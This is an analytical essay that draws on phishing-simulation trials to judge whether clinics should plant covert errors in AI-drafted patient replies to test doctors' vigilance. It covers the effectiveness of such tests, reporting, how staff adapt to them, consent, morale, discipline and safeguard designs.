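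This improvement would hardly hinder an attacker, who may need only one victim. If he emailed 20 people who decided independently, the chance of at least one clicking would fall from 95% to 92%. The lessons had little chance to do more, since over half the visits to them ended within ten seconds.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with three fake emails in six weeks. Of the 127 people in the control group who entered their details at least once, ten did so all three times, compared with one of 151 in the group that saw a lesson immediately after failing. Another group received no lesson after a first failure, just an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Of the 136 people in this group who failed at least once, two fell for all three emails.

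The warning worked about as well as the lesson, so the researchers conclude that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson's content. Their interviews support this. Most of those who had failed repeatedly knew the signs of phishing, but they were busy and weren't thinking about it when they opened their email.

| | 15-month trial | UC San Diego Health | Six-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
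| Time between tests | About two months | About one month | About two weeks |
| What the rates measure | Emails that fooled someone | Emails clicked | People fooled three times, among those fooled at least once |
| Rate without a lesson | 3.7% | 14% | 7.9% |
| Rate with a lesson | 4.6% | 12% | 0.7% |

The time between tests may help explain the different results. The Swiss researchers suggest that a reminder fades, and cite earlier research in which an exercise's effect lasted about 10 to 30 days. But the trials also differed in their emails and in how they defined failure, and a faded reminder cannot explain why people did worse than the control group. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt rare drills, and at the rate proposed for live work, a doctor would go about ten weeks between planted errors, longer than the gap in any of these trials.

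Everyone in the three trials received fake emails, so no trial compared tested and untested people. But the control groups probably behaved much like untested staff, because someone who never finds out that an email was fake can learn little from it.

### The case for testing anyway

Defenders of these tests care about reports as well as clicks, because a person who reports a phishing email can protect everyone else who received it. Employees in the 15-month trial had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they reported about 9% of the fake ones, more than twice as many as they fell for. Around a tenth of these reports arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 people, at least one would probably report it that quickly. In the trial's last five months, employees' reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns. Reporting did not decline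 during the trial.

This is good evidence for the button but weaker evidence for the tests. Another 6,300 employees who had the button but were not in the trial reported 4,075 emails, or about 0.65 each. The trial's participants reported about 0.23 each, not counting the fake emails. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may have had different jobs and the 6,300 may have received other tests, but it does not suggest that people need covert tests to keep reporting. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so their trial cannot answer this question.

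Defenders can also argue that the lessons were poor. In the UC San Diego trial, some lessons were static pages and others required people to answer questions. People who had completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who had received one without finishing it. People who completed static lessons showed no such reduction, and each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that interactive lessons teach people something. But finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so the people who finished may have been more conscientious to begin with.

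Finally, the tests measure how vulnerable an organisation is, but the score depends heavily on which email it sends. At UC San Diego, 1.8% of people clicked on a message about a suspended email account, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An employer could appear to halve its failure rate by choosing an email that is easier to spot.

Judging the lesson from ordinary test results is even harder. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that the records don't separate people's lasting vulnerability from real changes in their behaviour. Only people who fail receive the lesson, so they will tend to do worse than their colleagues later even if it helped them. To measure the lesson's effect, an employer needs a randomly chosen group that doesn't get it, as in these trials.

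### From clicking to checking AI output

An employee can pass a phishing test by ignoring the email, which takes no effort and usually does no harm. A doctor with forty AI-written drafts has to deal with them because patients are waiting for replies. Phishing tests are therefore a poor guide to how planted errors would affect how fast she works or her willingness to use good drafts.

A modest improvement could also matter more in a clinic. One click may let an attacker into a whole network, so an organisation gains little when an eighth fewer people click. But most wrong doses harm one patient each, so if doctors missed an eighth fewer, about an eighth fewer patients would come to harm.

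The finding that people lacked attention rather than knowledge probably carries over better. Many of the students in the life-support experiments also accepted wrong diagnoses that they knew how to check.

False reassurance could be a bigger problem with AI drafts than with email. Suppose a doctor approves a draft containing a planted overdose, and the clinic then tells her that it blocked the draft. She may conclude that the software catches dangerous doses, when it blocked this one only because the clinic had planted it. The clinic should tell her plainly that the system would have sent a real error to the patient.

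### How people adapt to tests

Once people know about the tests, they can learn to recognise them, much as screeners might spot a threat image that looks artificial. In the 15-month trial, the company put a warning banner above some of the fake emails. Staff who were shown a short banner fell for 998 emails, while an equally large group shown no banner fell for 2,994. But the banner never appeared on other suspicious emails, so some people may have learned that it marked a test.

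People can also come to assume that every suspicious email is a test. One employee Lain and colleagues interviewed after the six-week trial believed he had never received a real phishing email at work. He had fallen for two of the three fakes. Another said he had been sure two emails were bad but opened them anyway. A doctor could likewise dismiss a strange AI-written draft as a test.

Colleagues may warn one another about a test. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme that divided staff into 30 random groups to make this less likely, and never sent anyone the same email twice. A clinic could similarly give different planted errors to different doctors. But warnings from colleagues are very useful in a real attack, so a test that prevents them makes an organisation look more vulnerable than it is.

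Another way to get a good score is to report everything. This does little harm with email. Almost half the real emails that employees reported in the 15-month trial were harmless, but software sorted out most of them, and IT staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. A doctor who flags every draft has no such filter, and her under-reliance would cancel the benefit of the AI. There is little sign that small rewards encourage over-reporting. The Swiss company promised some staff a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, and they reported no more emails than anyone else.

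Staff may escape drills by switching to unmonitored AI tools. Phishing trials reveal little about this risk, because people can't easily move their work email elsewhere. But a doctor can paste a patient's message into a public chatbot, which may seem more accurate than the clinic's own AI because it has no planted errors. The clinic would then lose the chance to drill the doctor, as well as control over the patient's data.

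### Is it acceptable to deceive staff?

One defence of covert tests is that staff can consent to them in general without knowing when each will happen, as athletes do with random drug tests, but an employee who would lose her job by refusing has not consented freely. At the end of the six-week trial, the company explained the experiment to the participants and gave them 60 days to withdraw. Only 14 of more than 4,500 did, which suggests that few objected strongly, though withdrawing took some effort and could not undo the deception.

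The tests are also meant to protect third parties. Patients have not agreed to bear the risk of a doctor approving drafts unread, and most would probably accept the clinic occasionally misleading her to keep them safe. But this argument justifies the tests only if they reduce harm, and the phishing trials offer weak evidence that they do.

A third defence is that no other measure is realistic, since people behave differently when they know somebody is watching. This is a good reason to keep the timing of tests secret, but it does not justify hiding that they take place.

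Researchers can also argue that the employer was already using covert tests, which may justify studying the practice but does not justify starting it. The Swiss researchers got permission to skip informed consent partly because staff already knew that their employer sent deceptive emails. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that their analysis imposed no new burden, since the medical centre was running the tests anyway. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) answers concerns about consent in the same way.

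Planted AI errors also deceive people more personally than most phishing tests do. People expect fraudulent emails from strangers, but a clinic that plants errors misleads its doctors through a tool it has asked them to rely on. The closest phishing tests are those that imitate the employer. During the 15-month trial, the company had to cancel a test that imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive because it caused confusion.

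### Stress and trust

Evidence on morale is mixed. The 2020 review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* reports that most employees felt shocked, surprised and even angry at themselves when they learned they had fallen for a fake email. It warns that reprimands could damage trust in the employer and make people afraid to report real attacks. Ho and colleagues cite studies linking the tests to stress, lower confidence and fatigue from too many warnings.

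On the other hand, most of the 25 employees interviewed after the six-week trial thought the tests were a good idea. Several were relieved to have made their mistake in an exercise, while a few were annoyed. About 200 people had been invited to interview and these 25 volunteered, so they probably viewed the tests more favourably than their colleagues did. They were also used to such tests, which their company had run for years. Staff at a clinic that suddenly introduced planted errors might be less accepting.

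None of these studies shows whether the tests make people distrust genuine messages from their employer. This gap is serious because several of the most effective fake emails at UC San Diego looked like ordinary announcements about holidays or dress codes. The equivalent harm in a clinic would be staff trusting good drafts less.

### Discipline and bad luck

Some employers punish people who fail phishing tests, for instance by cutting off their internet access until they complete a course. In the most serious cases, staff risk losing their jobs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also reuse data from planted AI errors in performance reviews, even if they collected it to support the people checking the AI.

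Many people fail twice through bad luck, so punishing repeat failures may be unfair. The table compares how many people at UC San Diego Health failed with how many would have failed by chance if everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email.

| Number of tests failed | Expected if everyone were equally careful | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | About 65% | 56% |
| At least two | About 25% | 26% |
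| At least three | About 6% | 10% |
| At least four | Under 1% | 3.5% |

Some people are easier to fool than others, since far more failed four tests than would be expected by chance. But a rule that punished people after two failures would catch about as many people as it would if failures were random. The Swiss company's warning emails used this threshold, though the only penalty was compulsory training, which did not detectably help those who had to take it.

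When more than half the staff fail at least once, the employer should also look for the cause in the system. Ho and colleagues recommend spending money on technical defences rather than training, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. The warning banners in the 15-month trial made a far larger difference than any lesson, although some people learned to see them as the sign of a test. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that users of AI agents bear nearly all the responsibility for oversight without the means to do it well, and they recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. If a clinic gives a doctor only a minute to check each draft, its schedule is partly responsible for the errors she misses.

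### Designs that could reduce the harm

Researchers have tested few of the safeguards that they recommend.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tell staff that tests happen, but not when | Common practice, but these trials did not compare it with alternatives |
| Reveal a failure immediately or the next day | Tested, with no detectable difference |
| Threaten compulsory training | Tested; fewer people clicked repeatedly than with a lesson alone, but about as many entered their details |
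| Give feedback on correct reports | Tested; people who received it reported more |
| Report results only for groups | Untested |
| Let staff suspend tests | Recommended by Hunter and colleagues, but untested |
| Announce each test | Recommended after the six-week trial, but not tested in it |

The result on timing is of limited use because the groups differed in more than timing. People who heard about their failure the next day also had to complete the lesson within a week, and their supervisors enforced this. A clinic also can't wait until the next day to disclose a planted error, because a doctor may act on the error as soon as she catches it.

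The test of threats suggests that employers do not need them. The threat reduced repeated clicking more than the lesson did, but clicking is the less dangerous mistake, since people sometimes open a link to inspect the website. UC San Diego Health assured staff that the results of its tests would not affect their employment.

An employer could make such a promise more credible by deleting names soon after giving each person feedback. It would lose little, because drills are too rare to grade individual doctors fairly, and the employer can calculate a department's catch rate without names.

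Letting doctors suspend drills protects patients in an emergency, but doctors would probably do this when they are busiest, so the clinic would learn least about the hours when they are most likely to miss something. Hunter and colleagues also suggest that a manager could secretly schedule drills around emergencies, so that the doctor would not have to decide whether to suspend them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* describes another safeguard, used in an organisation where a committee of trusted staff meets before each round of fake emails to reduce the psychological impact. It is unclear how well this works.

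Announcing each test would remove the deception. Lain and colleagues suggest sending emails that are labelled as tests and ask people to practise reporting them, like a scheduled fire drill. An announced test cannot measure how alert people are on an ordinary day. But if phishing tests work mainly by reminding people of the danger, an open reminder might work as well as a covert test. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning staff to one or the other.
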